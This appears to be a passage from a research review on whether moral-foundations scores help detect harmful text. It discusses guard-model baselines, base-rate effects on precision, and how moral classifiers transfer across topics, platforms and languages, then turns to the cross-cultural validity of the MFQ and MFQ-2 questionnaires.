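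The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to distinguish violation from compliance in model-written prose, at least when someone supplies the relevant principle. It doesn't show that a text's care or purity score could distinguish them, because each principle comes with its foundation already assigned and the classifier never scores the text on that foundation.

Using this method on an assistant would raise the problem of which principles to check. If a detector checked all 522, and each check independently flagged 1% of harmless replies, more than 99% of harmless replies would be flagged at least once. Real errors would overlap, so fewer harmless replies would be flagged, but the error rate for a single check is also likely to be well above 1%.

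Fiction poses another problem because the classifier counts a character's theft as a violation. An assistant that writes a crime story at a user's request has usually done nothing harmful, so the classifier would need to distinguish describing a violation from encouraging or assisting one.

Chen and colleagues ran what may be the most direct test of an MFT scorer, MoVa, on model-written text. They used paragraphs from Duan and colleagues' work, each labelled as adhering to a foundation, opposing it or being unrelated to it. MoVa's accuracy was 0.91 on edited versions of these paragraphs, but only 0.60 on a second set adapted from a collection of human-written moral stories, though it still did better there than the other systems compared. MoVa had not been fine-tuned on either set, so overfitting can't explain the gap. The second set may simply be harder, or its labels may follow different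 conventions. These texts are narratives, so the results provide little evidence of how MoVa would handle advice or instructions.

### Rare harm and false alarms

As the earlier example of 1,000 texts showed, precision falls when harm is rare. The size of the fall follows from the detector's recall, its specificity (the share of harmless texts that it correctly leaves alone), and the share $\pi$ of texts that are harmful:

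$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\pi}{\text{recall}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

Take a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and give it 1,000 replies:

| Share harmful | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160/240 = 0.67 |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16/114 = 0.14 |

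The lower rate is probably closer to ordinary use. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) tested language models on three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful or toxic text, and the models responded safely about 85–95% of the time. Most ordinary users are not trying to elicit such text, so the share of harmful replies they receive should be much lower. To keep a precision of 0.67 when 2% of replies are harmful, the detector could flag only about 8 of the 980 harmless replies in every 1,000, a specificity of 0.992.

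Refusals further reduce precision, particularly for detectors that use moral features. If 5% of harmless replies were refusals and the detector flagged all of them because of their moral vocabulary, false alarms in the second row would rise from 98 to about 142, and precision would fall to 0.10. This drop would not appear in a test set without refusals.

Moral scores might be more useful as a second check on replies that a guard model has already flagged. Harm is more common among those replies, so the same classifier would be more precise there. If the second check also had a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and its errors were independent of the first, about 13 harmful and 10 harmless replies would remain of the 114 flagged. Precision would rise from 0.14 to 0.57, while overall recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. The gain depends on independence, because a moral scorer that makes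 the same mistakes as the guard model adds nothing, however accurate it is on its own.

### A test on harm-labelled replies

Any such test needs a strong baseline. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives these F1 scores for detecting harmful replies in BeaverTails:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9% |
| MD-Judge | 86.7% |
| GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| Probe on a language model's activations | 82.7% |
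| LlamaGuard2 | 71.8% |

BeaverDam has an advantage because its creators trained it on BeaverTails. Most of these systems are also several years old, so a current guard model would be a better baseline. The probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as input. Work by Yu and colleagues on moral directions suggests that those activations may already contain moral information, in which case separate moral scores would add little.

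The simplest experiment would add signed moral scores to a guard model's score in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid q,r)=\sigma\Big(b+u\,G(q,r)+t\,R(q,r)+\sum_f w_f\,m_f(q,r)\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the guard model's score, $R$ records whether the reply is a refusal, and $u$ and $t$ are their weights. Without $R$, the moral scores could appear to help just by identifying refusals. The researchers should fit the model with and without the moral scores, and include the lexical and non-moral controls from the four-arm test for posts.

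Researchers should also ask the language model that supplies the moral scores whether the reply is harmful, and use its answer as a baseline feature. A second baseline could replace the foundations with an equal number of ordinary harm categories, such as fraud and dangerous advice. If these categories do as well as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, the benefit comes from asking a capable model several questions, and the moral theory is unnecessary.

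BeaverTails contains more than one reply to the same question, so researchers can compare a safe and an unsafe reply to that question. Because the topic is the same for both, a scorer can't succeed just by recognising that questions about weapons are risky. Researchers could count how often the unsafe reply gets the worse moral score. Random guessing would be right half the time, and about 400 pairs would give a margin of error of five percentage points. The 5,000 replies in *Value FULCRA* already have signed value scores and safety labels, so a similar test for Schwartz's values would need no new annotation.

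Both replies to a question should stay in the same part of the data, as should comments from one thread. The results should be broken down by type of harm, because an overall average could hide a useful gain on hateful replies and a loss on honest factual errors. Moral scores are most likely to help with hateful replies, where the evidence from posts is strongest, and least likely to help with honest factual errors.

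BeaverTails consists of answers to risky questions, so the test also needs a random sample of everyday conversations with a current assistant to measure a realistic false alarm rate. The sample has to include replies with few or no moral words, like the smoke alarm instructions and the advice about sleeping pills, so it should not be selected with a moral word list.

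## Testing the moral scorer on new topics, platforms and languages

Moral scorers lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. The loss can be slight when only the topic changes and almost total when the platform changes, and it can be hidden by the usual averages. If a scorer misses the moral content of a text, the decision rule for detecting harm can't use that content, however widely people share the values involved.

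### How to measure transfer

The basic test is to train a scorer on one source, test it on a different target, and compare it with a scorer trained on the target. For a foundation $f$, the loss is:

$$\Delta_f=F1_f(T\to T)-F1_f(S\to T)$$

Here $S\to T$ means the scorer was trained on the source and tested on the target. Some studies instead compare the scorer's result on the target with its result on the source, $F1_f(S\to S)$. That comparison mixes the loss from transfer with the difficulty of the target, which may be harder to score even for a model trained on it.

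Each foundation needs its own result, since a scorer may still detect care in a new setting but completely fail to detect authority. The choice of average also matters. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, while micro F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so the most common label dominates, which in most moral datasets is "non-moral".

### New topics on the same platform

The seven sets of tweets in the MFTC allow a simple test, because the platform and labelling scheme stay the same while the topic changes. Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, fine-tuned BERT on six topics and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for every topic. They scored the ten poles plus "non-moral", with these macro F1 results:

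| Topic of the test tweets | Trained on the other six | Trained on this topic only | Trained on all seven | Always "non-moral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| All Lives Matter | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 2016 US election | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| MeToo | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Baltimore protests | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
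| Hate speech and offensive language | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

On average, the model trained on the six other topics did almost as well as the one trained only on the test topic, and on three topics it did better. But the six-topic model had far more training data, which helps with rare labels. The model trained on all seven topics is a fairer comparison, and it scored about eight points higher than the six-topic model.

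Variety in the training data made a large difference. Models trained on a single topic and tested on the other six had an average macro F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on those six. The most common error was labeling a moral tweet as non-moral. Confusing a virtue with its opposite vice made up under 4% of errors in every setting, which is encouraging for harm detection.

Errors on unfamiliar topics were also worse. When a model trained on the test topic disagreed with the majority label, in 20% of cases no annotator agreed with it. For the model trained on the other six topics, the figure was 40%.

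The hate speech portion is the most relevant to this subject but the least informative. The model's macro F1 there is 0.087, the same score it would get by labelling every tweet non-moral (an F1 of about 0.96 on that label and zero on the ten poles). Training on the hate speech tweets hardly helped, because 4,509 of the labels are non-moral and only 138 are harm, 67 degradation and 4 fairness.

That shortage is surprising, because Trager and colleagues found moral content in nearly all the hateful tweets they studied. The topic includes offensive tweets as well as hateful ones, which may account for some of the difference. The labelling rule may account for more, since a tweet in the MFTC counts as non-moral whenever no label won a majority. Either way, these labels can't test moral scorers on hate speech, so the result doesn't show that the scorers fail there.

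### Comparing what classifiers learn

A word can carry moral weight in one debate and none in another. To measure this, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality*, introduced a method called Tomea. For each topic, it estimates how much every word pushes a trained classifier towards a given pole, by comparing predictions with and without the word. It then takes the $n$ words that two topics, $A$ and $B$, have in common and measures how far apart their scores are:

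$$d_k(A,B)=\frac{\lVert i_{A,k}-i_{B,k}\rVert}{n},\qquad D(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10}d_k(A,B)^2}$$

The vector $i_{A,k}$ holds the words' standardised scores for pole $k$ in topic $A$, and $D$ combines the ten poles into one distance.

The Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets were one of the closest pairs, yet "treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in the first set and 2.6 in the second. "Embarrassing" was a strong sign of degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests (27.2) and almost no sign of it in tweets about Hurricane Sandy (−0.1). But "equality" was a strong sign of fairness in both the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets.

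To check the distances, the researchers showed people the ten most influential words for a pole in three topics and asked which topics were more alike. The answers correlated with the distances at 0.40 overall and 0.74 for fairness, but at −0.05 for purity, where the distances didn't match people's judgments.

Distance also correlated with accuracy on the other topic (−0.79), which suggests that practitioners could use it to predict how well a scorer will transfer. However, the researchers trained each classifier on the other six topics before the seventh, so the topic used to test transfer was never new to the model. The model trained last on Hurricane Sandy scored 0.88 on Black Lives Matter, higher than the 0.85 from training on Black Lives Matter alone. The correlation may therefore reflect how much of an earlier topic a model retained.

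The correlation also depends largely on two topics, Baltimore and hate speech, which have scarce moral labels, the largest distances and the lowest scores. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3. *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) also reports a strong link between shifts in moral content, language use and classifier performance, across tweets on seven social movements.

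More recently, Fu and Rizoiu ran CHARM on tweets about COVID-19, a topic that appears in none of these sets, and had three people label 100 of them without seeing its output. AUC averaged 0.84 over the ten poles, close to CHARM's results on familiar tweets. It was 0.90 for cheating and 0.83 for degradation but only 0.71 for harm, where the annotators also agreed least. The figures for single poles are rough because so few tweets were labeled, with only two positive examples for fairness.

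### From Twitter to Reddit and back

Changing the platform alters the length, tone and context of a text all at once. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) trained models on tweets from the MFTC and tested them on Reddit comments from the MFRC, then did the reverse. BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave very similar results.

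The table shows results for DistilBERT. In each cell, the first number is for a model trained on the platform being tested, and the second is for a model trained on the other platform.

| Label | F1 on Reddit | Recall on Reddit | F1 on Twitter | Recall on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.56 → 0.08 | 0.53 → 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| Fairness | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.46 → 0.05 | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.62 → 0.27 |
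| Loyalty | 0.41 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.40 | 0.53 → 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.38 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.45 → 0.30 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Non-moral | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.84 |

For every foundation, the model trained on Twitter missed at least 95% of the Reddit comments that expressed it, and it labeled nearly all comments non-moral. The model trained on Reddit also did worse on tweets than the Twitter model, but remained usable.

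On Reddit, mean F1 over the four foundations fell from 0.46 to 0.07, but this drop is hard to see in the overall scores. Micro F1 fell only from 0.69 to 0.62, and the share of comments with every label correct fell from 64.5% to 64.3%.

A small invented example explains why. Suppose that 65 of 100 comments are non-moral and the other 35 each express one foundation. A program that answers "non-moral" every time gets 65 labels right, adds 35 wrong ones and misses 35, so its micro F1 is:

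$$\frac{2\times65}{2\times65+35+35}=0.65$$

It also gets every label right on 65% of the comments, although its F1 for every foundation is zero. The model trained on Twitter behaved much like this program.

Micro F1 is also misleading about which direction of transfer is harder. Naranbat and colleagues compared each model's score on the new platform with its score on the platform it was trained on, and reported a drop of 14.9 points from Twitter to Reddit and 1.5 points from Reddit to Twitter. When the baseline is instead a model trained on the target platform, the drops are 6.4 and 10.0 points, so Reddit to Twitter looks harder. Only the scores for individual foundations show clearly that the Twitter model failed on Reddit.

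Differences in labelling probably cause part of that failure. The MFTC labels each foundation's virtue and vice separately, while the MFRC uses one label for both. Naranbat and colleagues kept only the labels with the same name in both collections and excluded tweets labelled with vices such as harm and cheating. The Twitter model therefore learned "care" from tweets about kindness and protection, but was then tested on Reddit comments, where the same label also covers cruelty. Its precision fits this explanation, since it was right 79% of the time when it labelled a Reddit comment as care.

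Merging the two poles before training, as Nguyen and colleagues did for Mformer, would have avoided the mismatch. The exclusions also removed harm and degradation, the poles most closely tied to hate speech, along with the entire purity foundation. The experiment gives strong reason to be cautious about averages, but it provides little evidence about how moral scores for hateful text would transfer.

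Naranbat and colleagues also propose a measure of stability called Moral Fairness Consistency. It equals one minus the difference between the share of tweets that the Reddit model flags for a foundation and the share of Reddit comments that the Twitter model flags for it. A high value doesn't mean the flags are right. Loyalty had the highest value, 0.97, although the Twitter model found only 3% of the loyalty comments.

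By this measure, authority is the least stable foundation, with a gap of 0.22 between the two shares. That gap is inconsistent with the precision and recall reported in the same paper. Given those figures, the Reddit model could flag that many tweets only if authority appeared in nearly half of them, but by majority vote it appears in under 5% of the MFTC.

### New kinds of text

Tweets and Reddit comments are at least both social media posts. Fu and Rizoiu also tested scorers on text of quite different kinds: 320 arguments from debates, about 29,000 short rules about everyday conduct, and 132 scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate the foundations. Each cell gives AUC, then F1:

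| Scorer | Debate arguments | Everyday rules | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.67 |
| MoVa | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.96 / 0.69 |
| Prompted Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Mformer | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.52 |
| MoralBERT | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

CHARM beat the other two fine-tuned models, Mformer and MoralBERT, on all three. MoVa, which prompts GPT-4o-mini without training, matched or beat CHARM on most measures. CHARM's F1 was 0.05 higher than MoVa's on the debate arguments, but it had a standard deviation of 0.08 across five different splits of those arguments, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

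AUC held up better than F1. CHARM's AUC was 0.87 on both MFTC tweets and debate arguments, but its F1 was 0.72 on the tweets and 0.54 on the arguments. It still ranked the arguments well, but thresholds chosen on other data no longer suited them. F1 also tends to be lower for rarer foundations. A detector that uses the raw scores as features and refits its weights would be less affected by the mismatched thresholds than one that uses yes-or-no labels.

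Fine-tuning itself can harm transfer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled tweets, comments and news sentences. The fine-tuned model's AUC was 0.85 on the arguments, 0.73 on the rules and 0.92 on the scenarios, below the prompted version each time. Both versions use the same underlying model, so a difference in base model can't explain the gap. Fine-tuning apparently fitted the model to patterns in social media and news that didn't apply to the other texts.

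#### Cooperation scores and training data

Fu and Rizoiu credit much of CHARM's transfer to its cooperation scores. Removing these scores lowered F1 more than removing any other component:

| Text | F1 with → without cooperation scores | AUC with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| Scenarios | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.89 → 0.82 |
| Everyday rules | 0.46 → 0.41 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
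| Rules written about chatbot replies | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.73 → 0.75 |

Removing the cooperation scores lowered both F1 and AUC on arguments and scenarios. On the two sets of rules, removing them lowered F1 but slightly raised AUC, so the drop in F1 must come from where the thresholds fell. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the largest AUC drops as occurring on the two sets of rules. The evidence that the scores help is therefore solid only for arguments and scenarios, the two smallest test sets.

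The training data mattered at least as much. Leaving out the Reddit comments cut CHARM's AUC from 0.87 to 0.59 on arguments and from 0.89 to 0.53 on scenarios, close to guessing. Leaving out the tweets or the news also hurt. This agrees with the finding from the MFTC that varied training text improves transfer. But leaving out the Reddit comments also cut AUC on MFTC tweets from 0.87 to 0.66, even though the model still trained on tweets. That training run may have gone wrong, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

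### New languages

A scorer trained in English may fail in another language even if the moral concerns are the same. The Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments that Vargas and colleagues labelled provide a test. Fu and Rizoiu report these AUC scores for the five foundations:

| Scorer | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Mformer | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| MoVa | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| CHARM | 0.82 | 0.38 |

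MoralBERT was barely better than guessing and Mformer only slightly better, as expected of models built for English. CHARM did best, but its training data included MFTCXplain, about a third of which is Portuguese tweets on Brazilian politics, and Vargas and colleagues used the same method to mark moral rationales in their comments. When Fu and Rizoiu removed MFTCXplain from the training data, CHARM's AUC fell to 0.69. MoVa's 0.78 is therefore the better evidence that a moral scorer can work in a language in which it has had no moral training.

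A model trained on the target data does considerably better than CHARM. Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned the Portuguese model BERTimbau on these comments, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 for moral labels. That is 0.11 higher than CHARM, but the gap is approximate because their average includes "non-moral" as a sixth label. Multilingual training doesn't guarantee a high score. The multilingual model mBERT reached only 0.52 after the same fine-tuning, although its training probably went wrong both here and on hate speech.

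#### MFTCXplain by language

MFTCXplain has 704 tweets in English, 621 in Italian, 608 in Persian and 1,067 in Portuguese, and roughly half of the tweets in each language are hateful. Annotators labeled each tweet as non-moral or gave it one to three poles, and marked the words that justified each pole. Trager and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether each tweet was hateful, choose its moral labels and mark the words that justified them. In each cell below, the first F1 score is for a prompt with no examples and the second for a prompt with four.

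| Language | GPT-4o-mini, hate | Llama, hate | GPT-4o-mini, moral | Llama, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| Persian | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.26 |

The moral scores are low in every language, even though the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched any annotator's label for the tweet. Without examples, both models scored highest in Italian, not English. Adding four examples moved Portuguese from the worst language to the best for hate speech detection with GPT-4o-mini.

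Such unstable rankings are weak evidence about the languages themselves, because each language's tweets came from different sources and had different annotators. The English tweets came from collections of offensive and political posts, the Italian ones from debates on politics and immigration, and the Portuguese ones from a single political episode. Two people labelled the Portuguese tweets and agreed well after discussing their differences, with kappa above 0.60 for every category. The other languages had one annotator each, so nobody can tell how much of a model's error in Persian comes from one person's labelling habits.

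The moral scores are also low because telling ten poles apart is much harder than recognising five foundations. On the same collection, Fu and Rizoiu got an average F1 of 0.52 on the five-foundation task with MoVa, which also uses GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and a current model may do better at either task.

### Translation into English

Translating text into English is a tempting shortcut, since most moral scorers work best in English. Vargas and colleagues tried it by passing their Brazilian comments through Google Translate and repeating their prompts in English. F1 changed as follows, with Portuguese first and English second:

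| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, hate | Llama, hate | GPT-4o-mini, moral | Llama, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate only | 0.864 → 0.739 | 0.822 → 0.740 | – | – |
| Hate only, with definition | 0.893 → 0.797 | 0.901 → 0.871 | – | – |
| Hate and morality | 0.870 → 0.745 | 0.826 → 0.725 | 0.369 → 0.378 | 0.370 → 0.360 |
| Hate and morality, with definition | 0.897 → 0.790 | 0.893 → 0.835 | 0.366 → 0.396 | 0.379 → 0.393 |

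Hate speech detection got worse under every prompt, while moral labelling barely changed. Vargas and colleagues suggest that translation may lose some of the meaning, or that the original labels may no longer fit because moral values don't carry over between cultures.

The main cause is more likely to be meaning lost in translation. The comments and the Brazilian annotators' labels stayed the same, so human judgements did not change. Many of the comments depend on slang, sarcasm or local references. For example, "Mito" ("myth") is a nickname for the former president Jair Bolsonaro, and a literal translation loses the reference. If different values were the main problem, the moral labels should have been affected most.

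The steady moral scores are weaker evidence than they look, because an F1 of 0.37 has little room to fall. A model might also apply a different standard of offensiveness when it reads English. Adding a definition of hate speech to the hate-only prompt cut the drop in Llama's score from 0.082 to 0.030. Since a definition can clarify the standard but can't restore a pun lost in translation, a change in standard may well explain part of the drop.

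To help separate the two causes, researchers could translate the comments into English and back into Portuguese, then use the original Portuguese prompts. If F1 stayed low, the translation must have lost information. If F1 recovered, the English prompts or the model's standards in English would be the more likely cause. Bilingual annotators could also label both versions to show whether readers judge the translated comments differently.

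### Comparison with ordinary hate speech classifiers

The transfer claim holds only if moral features lose less performance on new topics, platforms and languages than the features that ordinary hate speech classifiers use, so measuring the losses of moral scorers alone can't settle it.

A known weakness of word-based classifiers is that they can learn vocabulary specific to their training data. In *Exploring Stylometric and Emotion-Based Features for Multilingual Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection*, Markov, Ljubešić and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people in English, Slovene and Dutch. Even within this material, the word-based classifier did worse in all three languages when the researchers put each discussion thread entirely in either the training set or the test set, evidently because it had learned some vocabulary specific to particular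 threads.

The researchers then tried features that depend less on topic: parts of speech, function words such as "on" and "very", and words linked to emotions such as anger and disgust. On familiar English comments, these features reached a macro F1 of 0.75, against 0.79 for plain words. But they did better than words and short character sequences on unfamiliar text, which consisted of English posts from Twitter and Facebook on other subjects and Dutch posts from the question site Ask.fm.

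This makes the transfer claim more plausible, since it shows that more abstract features can perform worse on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text. But Markov and colleagues didn't test moral features. "Disgusting" and "sick" were among their most useful words, and these could signal either disgust or a purity violation. If emotion words transfer as well as moral ones, a detector may not need moral foundations theory.

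In the translation experiment, Vargas and colleagues ran matching prompts with and without the moral task. If attention to morality made detection more stable across languages, F1 should have fallen less with the moral task. With GPT-4o-mini and the plain prompt, it fell by 0.125 either way. Across all six matched pairs, including two with a description of the data, the loss was larger with the moral task in four, equal in one and smaller in one. This is only mild evidence against the transfer claim, because asking a model to name moral values is different from giving a classifier moral scores.

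A direct test would train several detectors on one community's harm labels and evaluate them on another's. One detector would use words, another emotion features, a third moral scores, and the fourth would be a fine-tuned language model. Each would be compared with a version trained on the target community. Liscio, Naranbat, Fu and their colleagues measured how well moral labels transfer, but they did not test a hate speech classifier on the same pairs of sources and targets.

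A transfer test should report each detector's score on the new community as well as how far that score dropped. If a word-based detector fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and one based on moral foundations fell from 0.62 to 0.55, the moral detector would have dropped much less but would still be the worse choice for the new community.

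## Whether the foundations are the same in every culture

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with questionnaires. Their results suggest that people in many countries recognise concerns much like care, loyalty and purity, but that these concerns relate to each other differently between countries. Purity scores are especially hard to compare. A harm detector works on text, however, and there is much less evidence on whether moral words signal the same concern in every language.

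### What the theory predicts

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes the foundations as "universally available but contextually variable", so MFT doesn't claim that everyone shares one morality. Zangari and colleagues explain the variation by what triggers a moral reaction. Waste and diseased people first triggered purity reactions, and in some modern societies immigration or sexual behaviour triggers them. The distress of one's own child first triggered care reactions, and baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger them too.

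Some acts that trigger a moral foundation in one culture are meaningless to outsiders. Atari and colleagues cite research among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Both acts broke purity rules about the pollution that death brings.

This implies that a detector's features should carry over to a new culture, but the words that activate them may not. An English purity list would match nothing in "He got a haircut on Tuesday", yet in that community the sentence could be a serious accusation. A detector trained on one culture's triggers should therefore miss some of another's, even if MFT is entirely correct.

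### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire can be used to compare two countries only if people with the same moral concerns answer it in the same way. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. They test it by modelling the answer $x_i$ to each item $i$:

$$x_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of a person's concern, such as purity. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how closely the answer follows that concern, the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), an analysis of questionnaires from Ghana, lists four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before:

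| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which foundation | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How a foundation relates to other things, such as religiosity |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the underlying concern |
| Strict | The variation left over in each item | Averages of the raw answers |

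Suppose a survey item asks whether swearing is wrong. For people with purity concern $\eta$, the average answer is $1+0.8\eta$ in country A and $2+0.8\eta$ in country B, where schools punish swearing. At $\eta=2$, people in A answer 2.6 on average and people in B answer 3.6. Comparing the countries' average answers would therefore suggest that people in B care more about purity, even if people in both countries care equally. But the loadings are both 0.8, so a researcher could still compare how strongly purity concern is associated with religiosity in the two countries.

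If the loading in B were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the item would barely measure purity there, and even that comparison would fail.

### The original questionnaire

In the original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to judging right and wrong, and how much they agree with 15 moral statements. Two large tests of its 20-item short form led to different conclusions about the five foundations.

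The first study covered students in 27 countries. Atari and colleagues report that it found the short form lacked the invariance needed to compare them. The problems began at the configural level. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible and suggests that the model had too many factors for the data. When the researchers pooled those nine countries, only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended foundation. The short form and the fixed item order may have contributed to these results.

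*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the second test, which covered 30 societies. It supported the five foundations in both WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and others, but the loadings differed between the two groups, which rules out most comparisons of scores. The two tests gave different results for the structure, but in both the scores weren't comparable across cultures. Atari and colleagues object to dividing the world into two groups in this way. Pooling many societies can also average out their differences, which may be why the five factors held up better in the second test.

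*Foundations of morality in Iran* compared Iranian and American answers to the MFQ and found that measurement invariance failed at the configural, metric and scalar levels. In interviews, Iranians also brought up *qeirat*, roughly a duty to guard the honour of one's family and country, which the researchers proposed as an additional foundation. Scores for the original five foundations would not show whether a text appeals to *qeirat*, although parts of *qeirat* might register as loyalty or purity.

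*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological questionnaires, likewise found limited evidence that the MFQ's structure holds outside the West.

### Splitting fairness in two

In response to such problems, Atari and colleagues wrote a new 36-item questionnaire, the MFQ-2. Its main theoretical change was to split fairness into equality, the concern that people receive the same treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that rewards match what people contribute. Critics had complained that MFT neglected equality, and earlier studies had found that people's views on the two were distinguishable.

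If one of two colleagues does three-quarters of the work, that colleague gets half of the bonus under equality and three-quarters under proportionality. Each colleague could call the other's preferred division unfair. But the same person can hold both concerns, wanting to reward merit and still worrying about inequality.

The researchers started with 116 candidate items and narrowed them down using samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested the questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 other nations. On average, equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21. The correlation was 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and −0.04 in Belgium, where how much people valued equality was almost unrelated to how much they valued merit. People who valued equality tended to be on the political left, and people who valued proportionality on the right.

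Later work gives the split some support. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, based on a Polish version of the MFQ-2, found that proportionality had a distinct role in judgements about sacrificing some people to save others.

Most moral scorers still merge fairness as equality with fairness as proportionality. Mformer, CHARM and MoVa would probably all label both "It's unfair that he earns ten times what she does" and "It's unfair that the lazy get the same as everyone else" as fairness. A harm detector trained on a forum where most fairness language attacks people on welfare as undeserving might give fairness a positive weight, and then flag ordinary demands for equal pay in a forum where people use fairness to mean equality.

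### How well the MFQ-2 travels

The new questionnaire fits the data better, but its results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. A common guideline for such models is a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95, where 1 is the best possible, and an average error measure called RMSEA of no more than 0.06. With all 19 nations pooled and every item free to load on several foundations, the CFI was 0.979 and the RMSEA 0.024. When Atari and colleagues fitted the six foundations to the nations as separate groups, the RMSEA was 0.052 and the CFI fell to 0.896. They call this a good fit and strong evidence that the structure is the same everywhere, but only the RMSEA meets the guideline.

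For loadings and intercepts they used a method called alignment. It doesn't require the nations to match exactly. It looks for a solution in which most values nearly match and only a few differ substantially, and by convention up to 25% may differ:

| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
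| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

The loadings are reassuring because they let researchers compare how a foundation relates to other things. The intercepts are less reassuring. Each foundation has 114 of them, one for each of six items in 19 nations. For purity, 45 differed, which is over the limit, and loyalty's 28 would have exceeded it with one more.

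The purity result affects one of the study's main findings, that purity scores rose more steeply with a nation's cultural distance from the United States than scores for any other foundation did. The average purity score was 4.19 out of 5 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. That gap is probably too large to be explained by differences in how people answer questionnaires, but smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

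The purity items also seem to cover a rather narrow range. The three with the highest loadings are about chastity, virginity before marriage and unusual sexual tastes. The other three, on foul language, natural medicines and treating the body "like a temple", had loadings below 0.30, and the temple item varied most between nations. Hateful texts usually express degradation in other ways, such as comparing people to vermin or filth. A community's score on the MFQ-2 purity scale may therefore poorly predict how its members react to that language.

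#### Relations between the foundations

In American data, Atari and colleagues found the familiar two groups, one containing care and equality and one containing the remaining four foundations. They then looked for groups in each of the 19 nations, and in 16 all six foundations formed a single group. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States. Peru also had two groups, but equality was paired with purity.

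The most connected foundation was authority in 14 nations, loyalty in Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco.

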